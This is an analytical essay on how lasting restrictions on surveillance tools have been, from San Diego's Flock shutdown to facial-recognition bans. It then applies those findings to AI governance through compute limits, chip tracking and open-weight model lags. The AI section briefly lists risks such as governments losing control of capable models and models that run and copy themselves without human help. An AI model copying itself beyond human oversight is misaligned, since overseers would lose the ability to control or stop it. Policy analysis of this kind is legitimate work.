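San Diego had already shut down one camera network. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by the immigrant-rights group PANA, traces that network to a $30 million plan from a decade earlier for streetlights with sensors. The city's Sustainability Department wanted to measure traffic and find free parking spaces. Police took more than a year to realize that some 3,000 of the lights had cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. It helped them investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant, and later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. Residents objected that nobody had told them the police were watching, and the whole system was off by late summer 2020.

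In 2023 the city council approved a new system with 500 streetlight cameras connected to Flock's plate readers, so the 2020 shutdown turned out to be a delay of about three years.

As late as June 2026, the San Diego council voted to keep the new system. In October Stephen Whitburn, a councilman who had repeatedly supported the cameras, changed his mind because immigrant families were afraid of them. On November 12, residents learned that police had used the cameras during an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. Another supporter, Raul Campillo, withdrew his backing the same day.

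PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a report by the broadcaster KPBS, explains that Campillo's change of mind gave opponents six likely votes out of nine, enough to override a veto by the mayor, Todd Gloria. Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals", but on November 13 he promised not to veto a decision to end the program. Three days later the council voted 7 to 0 to end it, with two members absent.

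By noon the next day every officer had lost access, except two administrators who were shutting the system down. The city said it would keep records that police had already saved as evidence and delete the rest. The camera supplier agreed to remove the cameras for free. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a network of mounted plate readers.

Gloria said that San Diego had some of the strongest privacy safeguards in the country but that "safeguards alone are not enough". But one of those safeguards helped end the program. A city ordinance requires the council to review each surveillance technology every year, so opponents didn't have to wait for the contract to expire.

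### From Flock to Axon

Other cities kept plate readers but changed suppliers. Most known cases involve Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In February 2026, Denver's mayor announced that the city would leave Flock and proposed a one-year contract with Axon, according to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026). CBS News' *Denver city leaders say new Axon surveillance system adds privacy safeguards* reported that officials considered the technology "here to stay". Kenosha, Wisconsin, is replacing 31 Flock cameras with 31 from Axon, according to FOX6 News' *Flock out, Axon in*.

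Fresno, California, made the same choice on December 3, 2026, after residents campaigned against Flock for almost a year. Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, reports that the council unanimously approved a five-year agreement worth about $26.6 million. The agreement includes 88 plate readers and many other products, including software that answers non-emergency calls. The new readers will replace Flock's by February, but the council must first vote on an ordinance governing their use.

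Schneier (2026), in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, doubts that switching from Flock to Axon makes much difference to privacy. The switch might even increase surveillance, because Axon's fixed camera combines a plate reader with live video. However, a city that leaves Flock removes its cameras from Flock's shared search and can seek stricter rules in its new contract. Douglas County, Colorado, said it was moving to Axon partly to own its data. Flock's CEO, Langley, replies in Axios' *Flock CEO says DCSO will regret swap* (2026) that Flock's customers already own theirs.

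Nobody yet knows what share of the departing cities made this kind of switch. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, counts at least six that moved to Axon in the summer of 2026. Secure Justice's figures imply about 112 departures in July and August, so the confirmed switches are roughly 5 percent of the total. That is a minimum, because Secure Justice's tracker does not record what a city did next. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* refers to both "many cities and towns" and "a handful". A better estimate would require checking each of the 214 places some months after it left.

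Counting cities could also mislead, because their networks differ widely in size. San Diego's 500 cameras are more than four times the number Fresno and Kenosha are buying combined.

*Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tempe, Arizona, had turned off its Flock system by September 2026 and was ending its contract. If Tempe buys no replacement, it will count as a stop, along with San Diego. But police can still get license-plate data in a city that buys no replacement. A shopping center or homeowners' association can keep its own Flock cameras after the city cancels its contract, and share the data with police. Police can also ask a neighboring department to run a search, as Austin's officers did with facial recognition after their city banned it.

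### What changed for the customers who stayed

On August 13, 2026, Flock announced changes to its whole network. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) describes four. Flock cut the standard time for keeping records from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence in a particular case. Officers would have to enter a case code before each search. The system would lock out anyone whose searches looked abnormal, and each city could choose which types of crime outsiders could search its data for.

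The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* welcomes the shorter storage period only cautiously because it recommends 48 hours. It also notes that Flock admits about 90 percent of searches take place within a week of the recording. By that figure, the remaining 23 days of a 30-day storage period served about a tenth of searches but accounted for more than three quarters of the stored records.

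Each customer can change the seven-day default, and Gioino reports that the Los Angeles contract guarantees five years. But defaults still matter in a network with thousands of members, as they did with Microsoft's Recall. The roughly 4 percent of customers who left probably helped bring about a redesign that affects many of the rest. Drivers in towns that never debated the cameras may benefit more from the new default than from anything San Diego did.

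### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police departments say the cameras let them find a stolen car or a fleeing suspect within hours. Tempe, which gave up its cameras, said they had helped its police, and Campillo called them "a proven tool" in the statement withdrawing his support.

The evidence is weaker than such statements suggest. In 2024 Flock published a study by its own employees estimating that police use its technology to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. American police solve only about a fifth of reported violent and property crimes, so if the estimate were right, Flock's cameras would have helped solve about half of all solved cases. That is hard to believe, because most of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies were not Flock customers.

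In a 2011 experiment, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrol cars with plate readers to crime hot spots in two neighboring parts of Virginia and found no measurable effect on crime. But they tested only a few readers on patrol cars, and a fixed network is more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them. The cameras may well help in many individual cases without noticeably changing a city's crime rate.

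The cancellations of 2026 will allow a better test. Researchers could compare the share of car thefts and robberies that police solve in San Diego before and after November with the share in similar cities that kept their plate readers.

### Reversing a system that works

San Diego voted four days after news of the misuse broke and shut down its plate readers less than a day later. Under Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, we would expect a system that police had used for about three years to be harder to remove. The plate readers were easier to remove than a dam or a power grid because the city had not torn anything up to install them, the cameras hang on poles that have other uses, and a supplier runs the software under a contract with an end date.

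But police and politicians had come to rely on the cameras. Fresno councilman Mike Karbassi said he could not take away a tool that police had long used to solve violent crimes, because of what might happen next: "I don't want that on me." A politician who removes a camera risks blame for the next unsolved murder, whether or not the camera would have helped. Keeping one draws little blame until somebody misuses it, which is roughly what happened in San Diego.

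These decisions are strong evidence that a community can give up a surveillance tool that is already installed and useful, but much weaker evidence that most communities will. More than nine in ten of Flock's customers stayed, and the cities that switched to Axon rejected Flock but kept the technology. Some of the decisions are only weeks old and could still be reversed, as San Diego's first shutdown was after three years. Denver planned on a one-year contract, so it should have an early chance to reconsider, while Douglas County's agreement with Axon runs until about 2037.

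## What separates restrictions that lasted from those that did not?

Restrictions on surveillance technology mostly lasted when those with the power to reverse them lost little by keeping them. Whether a restriction was a law or only a company's promise mattered less. The table shows the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | Outcome | Who decided | Legal form | How long it has lasted | Did the job move elsewhere? |
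|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Stopped | Companies and customers | None | About 30 years | Partly, to wiretap rules for phone companies and secret NSA work |
| Total Information Awareness | Stopped | Congress | Ban on spending | 23 years | Partly, to intelligence agencies |
| British identity register | Stopped for citizens | Parliament | Act of Parliament | Almost 16 years | Partly, to private identity checks |
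| British digital ID plan | Stopped | Prime minister | None | Under 5 months | Partly, to private identity checks |
| Airport body-scanner images | Redesigned | TSA, then Congress | Act of Congress | More than 13 years | Some old machines went to jails |
| Police facial recognition in San Francisco and Austin | Mostly stopped | City lawmakers | City bans | 7 and 6 years | A little, to other police agencies |
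| Police facial recognition in Virginia | Narrowed | State legislature | State law | Complete ban lasted 1 year | No need, since most use became legal again |
| Police facial recognition in New Orleans | Narrowed and displaced | City council | City ordinance | Complete ban lasted 19 months | Yes, to a private camera network |
| Live facial recognition in the EU | Narrowed | EU lawmakers | EU law with exceptions | Almost 2 years | Unknown |
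| Google's face search | Delayed and displaced | Google | None | 15 years | Yes, to Clearview and PimEyes |
| Clearview's sales to private companies | Narrowed | Clearview and the groups that sued it | Court settlement | 4 years | Partly, to PimEyes |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's sales to police | Narrowed slightly | The companies | Promises | 6 years | Rivals were already selling |
| Apple's photo scanner | Stopped | Apple | None | 5 years | No |
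| Microsoft's Recall | Delayed and redesigned | Microsoft | None | Delay of 10 months | No |
| San Diego's streetlight cameras | Delayed | City officials | City decision | 3 years | Yes, to new cameras |
| San Diego's plate readers | Stopped | City council | Council vote | Under 1 month | Too early to tell |
| Plate readers in Denver and Fresno | Displaced | City officials | New contracts | No real gap in use | Yes, to Axon |

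It is easy to find a false pattern in 17 rows of well-known cases, so any explanation also needs checking against other collections.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make an organization give up an algorithm. It counted an algorithm as abandoned if the organization stopped designing, developing or using it because of actual or possible harm, but not if the organization repaired it and carried on. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 and were still using the other 16.

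The researchers began with cases they already knew and searched the web for more. They went through every incident in three public databases of harm from algorithms, asked activists and other academics for examples, and looked separately for cases outside the United States and Europe. They picked 40 that covered a range of uses and had enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. Eleven of the 40 come under facial recognition and three under predictive policing. Others involve chatbots, exam grades, hiring and welfare benefits.

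The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped or repeated a phase.

1. **Discovery.** People learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had been trying out crime-prediction software for 20 months before a research paper made it public.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics test the algorithm or investigate how officials chose it. In Missouri, nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate what a planned system would do to their home care.
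3. **Dissemination.** Critics take what they have found to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner responds. After an activist posted harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, an executive at the charity that ran it accused her of lying and later withdrew the accusation.
5. **Decision.** The owner keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
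6. **Death.** The organization switches to another method, and people whom the algorithm harmed may seek compensation.

The charity shut Tessa down two days after the activist's post. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child-welfare calls about two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Court cases took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours winning a settlement over home-care budgets. Most of the organizations that abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily.

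Some of these endings were only partial. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use. Johnson and colleagues call this reincarnation. They counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one police department had dropped it, although dozens had used it.

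They also identified seven factors that affected whether an algorithm was dropped, or how quickly. Consumer products were dropped faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. A standalone chatbot was easier to drop than a system on which other work depended, such as one that allocated home care. Public notice before launch made it easier to get an algorithm dropped, as did giving outsiders a way to test it. Visible criticism also helped, especially in the press. So did lawmakers who were willing to write new rules, since a new ban took far less time than a lawsuit under an old law. The last factor was the owner's stated purpose. If a state says openly that an algorithm will cut spending, critics can argue against that aim.

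These factors are plausible, but the researchers found them by comparing timelines and did not test them statistically. The apparent effect of press coverage is especially doubtful because the sample included only cases with plenty of public documents.

### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

The researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation, so the share of their cases that ended in abandonment could be far above or far below the true rate. Suppose critics have campaigned against 400 algorithms. The sample could overstate the rate if owners abandoned only 40 but these made the news and left good records, or understate it if owners abandoned 320, most of them so quietly that hardly anyone wrote about it.

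| | Abandonment is rare | Abandonment is common |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms abandoned | 40 | 320 |
| Algorithms kept | 360 | 80 |
| Abandoned algorithms in the sample | 24 (60 percent of them) | 24 (7.5 percent of them) |
| Kept algorithms in the sample | 16 (about 4 percent of them) | 16 (20 percent of them) |
| Rate in the sample | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| True rate | 10 percent | 80 percent |

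Both versions produce 24 abandonments in 40 cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to list all the contested algorithms and then check what happened to each. Few governments keep a register that would make this possible.

A larger collection, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), has a similar problem. It found 61 automated systems that government agencies had paused or canceled, but it did not count the systems that survived, so it cannot show what share were stopped. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a review of why people abandon AI systems or never build them, also collects reasons but not frequencies.

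Redden and colleagues also show that dropping a failed product can easily be mistaken for restraint, even though the agency isn't giving up a tool that works. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, more than criticism or protest by civil society (26) or legal action (19). These figures overlap because many decisions had several causes.

### Aerosols, reactors and deliberate infection

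The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that people could have gained a lot from but did not pursue because of possible harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases where the possible gains were far larger than in any surveillance program.

One was spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Yet no country has done it. Scientists long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Environmental groups then helped to block two planned outdoor experiments.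 Without such experiments, governments could not learn how safe the method was, and that uncertainty was a reason not to use it.

That restraint has since weakened. An American company, Make Sunsets, has released sulfur dioxide from balloons, and in 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

Nuclear power allows a better comparison because rich countries with access to the same technology made different choices. According to the group's nuclear study, France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new plants. Italy still imports electricity from France, so it has partly moved its nuclear generation across the border.

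The United States never banned nuclear power, but reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts attributes the rise to increasingly strict safety rules. American utilities have finished only two reactors begun since 1978. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with cheaper reactors could have saved $16 billion a year, but that replacing natural gas would have saved very little. Cheap gas may therefore partly explain why utilities have built so few reactors recently.

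Some of these refusals are ending. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. TIME's *What Happens When Big Tech Goes Nuclear?* (2025) describes Silicon Valley's bet on a nuclear revival, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power.

The last case was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The first for Covid-19 began in London in March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that earlier trials would have saved 100,000 to a million lives, though this figure is very uncertain. The group attributes the lack of earlier trials to the incentives of ethics boards, which are blamed if a volunteer dies but not if a vaccine arrives a month late. PharmaVoice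 reports that about 30 challenge trials still start each year, or 2 percent of all infectious-disease trials.

According to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), the main weakness of all three studies is that it is unclear who could have collected the gains. Getting a vaccine a month earlier is worth a great deal to the world but perhaps not much to Pfizer. If no company or government stood to collect most of the money, the totals overstate the temptation.

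### Weapons and machines that nobody finished

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, surveyed a much broader range of technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He notes that states considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas also includes civilian projects, such as French hovertrains and an early Soviet plan for a national computer network.

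Maas thinks three features made it easier for a state to give up a technology on its own. Development took a long time, had uncertain benefits and produced nothing profitable to sell before it was finished. A single institution controlled the work, so one decision could end it. The public also disliked the technology.

Maas's list mixes technologies that people chose to restrain with technologies that failed for other reasons, as he partly acknowledges. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and the American plan for an X-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion never worked as promised. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for gasoline cars, which were seen as more masculine and better for touring, but heavy batteries and short range could explain it equally well. He has described his full list as about 160 candidate cases, many of which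 need further analysis.

Maas argues that historians can also make the opposite mistake and overlook real restraint. Once a state has dropped a technology, people tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable. Abandoned plans leave fewer traces than finished weapons, and many were secret, so every list of restraint probably misses some real cases.

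### Testing the explanations

A binding law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting restriction. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their binding bans within two years, while Apple has kept to a decision it had only announced for five years. A mistaken belief that a law exists can also delay a technology. According to Verfassungsblog, English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

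Law seems to help most when it makes starting again expensive. The British act of 2010 required the government to destroy its identity register, so ministers who wanted a new one in 2025 had to start from scratch. A law can also bind companies that would never restrict themselves voluntarily. The Illinois biometric law restricted Clearview, which had not held back when larger companies did.

The scope of a restriction makes a clearer difference. Denver and Fresno rejected one supplier, Flock, but kept plate readers. San Francisco and Austin banned facial recognition from any supplier, and their police are known to have obtained only a few searches from other agencies. But New Orleans restricted only its own officials, so a private network could scan faces for them. Sandberg describes a broader approach in *Differential Technology Development*. Since 2006, American law has barred banks and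 card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Some gamblers get around this, but a site can't escape it by changing its name.

Visible harm can strengthen or weaken support for a restriction. In San Diego, plate readers quickly lost the support they needed after they were misused. In New Orleans, a rise in homicides helped end the complete ban on facial recognition. Korzekwa points out that opponents of nuclear power still cite old accidents, which could mean that the accidents changed people's minds or only that they are useful in an argument. Whom people blame may matter more than the harm itself. Ethics boards hold back because they fear blame for approving a harmful trial, while city politicians keep the cameras because they fear blame for an unsolved murder.

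Mechanize's founders argue that governments can hold a technology back only if a good substitute exists. The airport scanners fit this claim, since another company already sold machines that complied with the new law, and so does cheap gas. Geoengineering fits less well, because cutting emissions fast enough to have the same effect would cost far more. But most of geoengineering's benefits are decades away, so a government could delay it and lose little in the short term. A substitute evidently makes restraint easier, but the cases don't show that one is necessary.

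A determined buyer is the best single predictor in the table that a restriction will fail. Judging determination by whether the restriction failed would be circular, but earlier use of the technology is a reasonable measure. San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it, and the ban has lasted. New Orleans's police had used it for at least two years, and their superintendent campaigned to get it back. The main exception is San Diego, where police had used plate readers for about three years, but the city's decision is only weeks old.

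Rivalry between states hardly appears in the table, because most of the cases concern local police or companies. Total Information Awareness fits the idea that rivalry weakens restraint, since Congress let foreign-intelligence work continue. The weapons Maas describes show that restraint is possible despite rivalry. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear warheads when they gave up death dust, so neither was left defenseless. Sandberg adds lasers designed to blind soldiers, which a treaty banned in 1995 before any army had used them in battle, though armies can still use lasers that only dazzle people. He concludes that none of the bans he surveyed "have been watertight".

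### How old must a ban be?

A ban may have survived only because it is new. If every ban had a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, 90 percent would survive one year but only 48 percent would survive seven. A researcher who studied only new bans would think bans more secure than they are. This is a serious problem for the plate-reader cases, because most of the departures from Flock happened in 2026.

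City bans on facial recognition are older, and they are easier to count because ordinances are public. About 23 cities had bans in late 2021, and 21 cities or counties had them in May 2024. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that roughly nine in ten bans survived for at least two and a half years. This is much better evidence about durability than the figure of 24 out of 40, though police don't necessarily obey a ban that is still in force.

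Even a long-standing ban may have changed little. To measure its effect, we need to know what would have happened without it. San Francisco's ban, for example, may have deterred someone from proposing a purchase in 2022. A comparison with similar cities that had no ban could reveal such effects, if researchers chose those cities before looking at the results.

### Which predictions survive?

Nomological determinism, the strictest form of technological determinism, fits the evidence poorly. Facial recognition has become cheaper and better since 2019, yet most city bans have survived, and Italy has gone without nuclear power for 36 years. Heilbroner's milder claim is about the order in which technologies appear, which these cases don't test.

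Constructivists predicted lasting differences between places, and many exist. London and San Francisco still differ over facial recognition, and France and Italy over nuclear reactors. But Winner's emphasis on power explains better than constructivism why the large majority of Flock's customers stayed, since police departments want the cameras and influence the councils that pay for them.

The evidence for the account that Dotson attributes to Ellul and Winner is mixed. San Diego's yearly reviews forced its council to discuss more than cost and solved crimes, and the council ended the program. New Orleans had also debated privacy, but its council still weakened the ban.

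Hughes's idea of technological momentum still holds if we measure momentum by how much other work depends on a system, not by the system's age. San Diego could switch off its three-year-old plate readers in a day. When courts struck down benefits algorithms, officials had to quickly find another way to decide who got care. Momentum can also work against a technology. Korzekwa argues that because the United States built fewer reactors, its engineers learned less about building them cheaply, which discouraged more building.

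Redden and colleagues classed 18 of the 61 decisions they found as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, most of them on facial recognition, though they warn that some of the police forces affected may already have tried it. Collingridge's dilemma suggested that such early bans would be rare, but the dilemma is weaker when places adopt a technology at different times, because a city without it can learn from another city's mistakes.

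Dafoe's theory of competitive selection correctly predicts that restraint would be weaker in national security than in local policing, though Total Information Awareness is the only clear test of this in the table. New Orleans fits his prediction that restraint fails after a visible loss. Italy is harder for the theory to explain, because it has refused nuclear power, a useful technology, for decades beside a neighbor that relies on it. An Italian government that favored nuclear power estimated the cost of refusing it at more than €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to about €1.8 billion a year. That is roughly 0.1% of Italy's annual output, so competition has put little pressure on the country to reverse its policy.

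## How far does the evidence from surveillance carry over to AI?

Restrictions on surveillance technology mostly lasted where the people who could lift them lost little by leaving them in place. With AI, more people would have to hold back, and many of them would lose more by doing so. But AI depends on chips that very few companies can make, which gives governments a means of control they never had over cameras or face-matching software.

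### More uses, larger gains and private buyers

A government that banned general-purpose AI would take away many uses at once and give everyone who relied on any of them a reason to object, whereas a city that gives up license-plate readers loses only the ability to look up cars.

On the other hand, because AI has many uses, restricting one of them gives up less. A state that keeps AI out of sentencing leaves its lawyers free to use it for other work. But such limits are harder to check than a decision not to buy license plate readers, because an AI assistant that a city buys for writing letters could also be used to rank welfare applicants.

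The size of the possible gains is the strongest reason to expect AI to be harder to restrain than earlier technologies. Nobody has shown that a city lost residents or businesses because its police lacked facial recognition, and refusing nuclear power costs Italy about a thousandth of its output. AI that did a large share of skilled work could be worth far more than either, and an army might benefit before the economy did. AI companies can also keep much of the gain, whereas no company stood to collect most of the benefit from earlier vaccine trials. However, large gains are a reason to deploy AI only if the buyer expects to control it. A government that fears losing control of a more capable model has a selfish reason to wait, which police chiefs did not have with cameras.

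Police buy most of their surveillance tools with public money, so a council can reject them in one vote. No public body has to approve a private firm's purchase of AI, so keeping AI out of an industry such as insurance would require each company to decide against it separately. But private firms are exposed to lawsuits. Madison Square Garden's owner used facial recognition in New York but not at its theater in Chicago, where Illinois law let people sue over it. A law that made companies pay for harm their AI systems cause could similarly narrow the use of AI without banning it.

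### Secret training and copied models

People outside an AI company can't see it train a model the way they can see a camera on a pole. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Barnett, who is not the Barnett of Mechanize, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of more advanced AI.

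Surveillance was often secret too, as with the live alerts that New Orleans police received. But reporters and residents used public records to expose the searches in Austin and Pflugerville, and public-records laws generally don't cover private companies. This makes AI harder to restrain, because people can't campaign against a system they don't know about.

AI is also much easier to copy. A plate-reader network needs cameras, poles and stored records of cars, so stealing only its software would be of little use. A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Barnett puts the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no government can recall it the way a council can end its officers' access to Flock.

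Even an unreleased AI model is hard to get rid of. A British minister could help shred the hard disks that held the national identity register, but training a large AI model leaves copies on many machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

### Chips, buildings and a few companies

Clearview's founders built their face search with a couple of engineers, some servers and credit card debt. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. According to Barnett, a few factories make virtually all the best ones. Those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly, and for the machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a government tracking new chips will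 probably have only a few factories to watch for some time.

Large training sites are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei complex in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. Vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans showed that buildings were running. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales as well, they concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000.

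Satellites can't show whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to know how China uses its computing power, the US government would need something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

Only a few companies develop the leading models, so a regulator could deal with each directly, which would be impossible with some 18,000 American police agencies. But AI lacks two features that Maas thought helped states abandon a technology, because no single institution controls it and developers can sell each version while they work on the next.

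### A proposed limit on training

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. He bases his answer on an international agreement that he helped to draft in 2025, which would work like this:

1. Governments forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation.
2. Owners move every group of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers.
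3. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using those chips for forbidden training.
4. Authorities track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
5. Governments restrict research that would defeat the limit, such as methods that need less computation or that spread one training run over many small sites.
6. Countries verify each other's compliance.

Barnett would restrict training but let people keep using existing models, because training takes far more chips. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight chips, the 100,000 that trained it could run 12,500 copies. Inspectors would have to watch sites with tens of thousands of chips to prevent training, but they would have to find every eight-chip server to prevent use.

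Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Difficulty of reversing it | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; nobody deters or punishes violations |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes, for example through a war between the United States and China |
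| Almost impossible | Training methods keep getting more efficient; new methods make the limit obsolete; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can run and copy itself without human help |

Three of the four reversible problems are political, which fits the surveillance record. New Orleans loosened its facial recognition ban, and San Diego turned against cameras it had supported months earlier. All five problems in the bottom row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. These ratings are Barnett's judgments, and he gives no probabilities for them.

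Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model very broadly. The definition covers a model that could itself cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. He assumes that existing models don't meet this definition. But AI companies already use their models to speed up their own research, so a critic could argue that some do. In that case his plan would also have to restrict the use of models, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

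He concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so he concludes that governments should act early. This argument suits an institute that wants a halt, and it would support early action in any year, whatever the evidence. Yet the measures he wants now would require much smaller sacrifices than a halt. They include chips that report their location, sales of computing access instead of chips to small customers, mandatory reports on AI capabilities and incidents, and talks with China. A government that doubts the danger could adopt them to keep its options open.

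### How long would a limit on training hold?

A limit on computation weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose governments want to prevent a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, the same ability will take 10²⁶ ÷ *f*ⁿ operations after *n* years.

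An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The table shows how many of these chips would be needed to finish the training in 100 days.

| | Falling threefold a year | Falling sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ operations, 29,000 chips | 10²⁶ operations, 29,000 chips |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,200 chips | 3 × 10²² operations, 8 chips |
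| After five years | 4 × 10²³ operations, 120 chips | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, 1 chip for about five minutes |

If inspectors ignored groups of fewer than 100 chips, the limit would work for about five years at the slower rate and about 17 months at the faster one. They could extend that time by monitoring smaller groups, but they would have many more sites to visit.

The fastest rate surely can't last five years, since one chip could then train a leading model in minutes. That estimate comes from Barnett's co-author Scher and measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the computing power needed to match an existing ability falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from the finished model or even train on its answers. They couldn't do so if a limit took effect before anyone built the forbidden model, so a slower rate may be a better guide in that case.

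The number of chips is growing as well. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues for four years, 1 percent of the total will exceed all the AI computing power in use today. Inspectors who tracked 99 percent of the world's chips could therefore still miss enough for a very large training run.

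This might happen through smuggling. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would buy about 62,000 chips, twice as many as the 10²⁶ run needs. They would help a secret project only if someone could assemble and power them without attracting attention.

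Restrictions on research would slow the fall in the computation needed for advanced AI, but the surveillance cases offer no model for them. City bans on facial recognition did not restrict research, and Clearview built its algorithm from published work. Scientists did hold back research on geoengineering for decades, but few people stood to get rich by breaking that taboo. Barnett suggests interviewing leading AI researchers regularly. He argues that few people can advance the field, so others would notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret program. That safeguard would fail once AI systems could do the research.

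### Rivals a few months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how quickly freely downloadable models catch up with proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a public proprietary model had scored at least as high on a common index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

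Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may tune their models to public tests, knowingly or not. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

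Clearview had a working face search about six years after Google withheld its own. By these measures, an AI company that withholds a model today might see a comparable one free to download in three to ten months. The delay could be longer, because followers learn from the leaders' products and nobody knows how fast they would advance alone. Even so, a rule that binds only American companies seems likely to delay the release of comparable models by months rather than years. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models.

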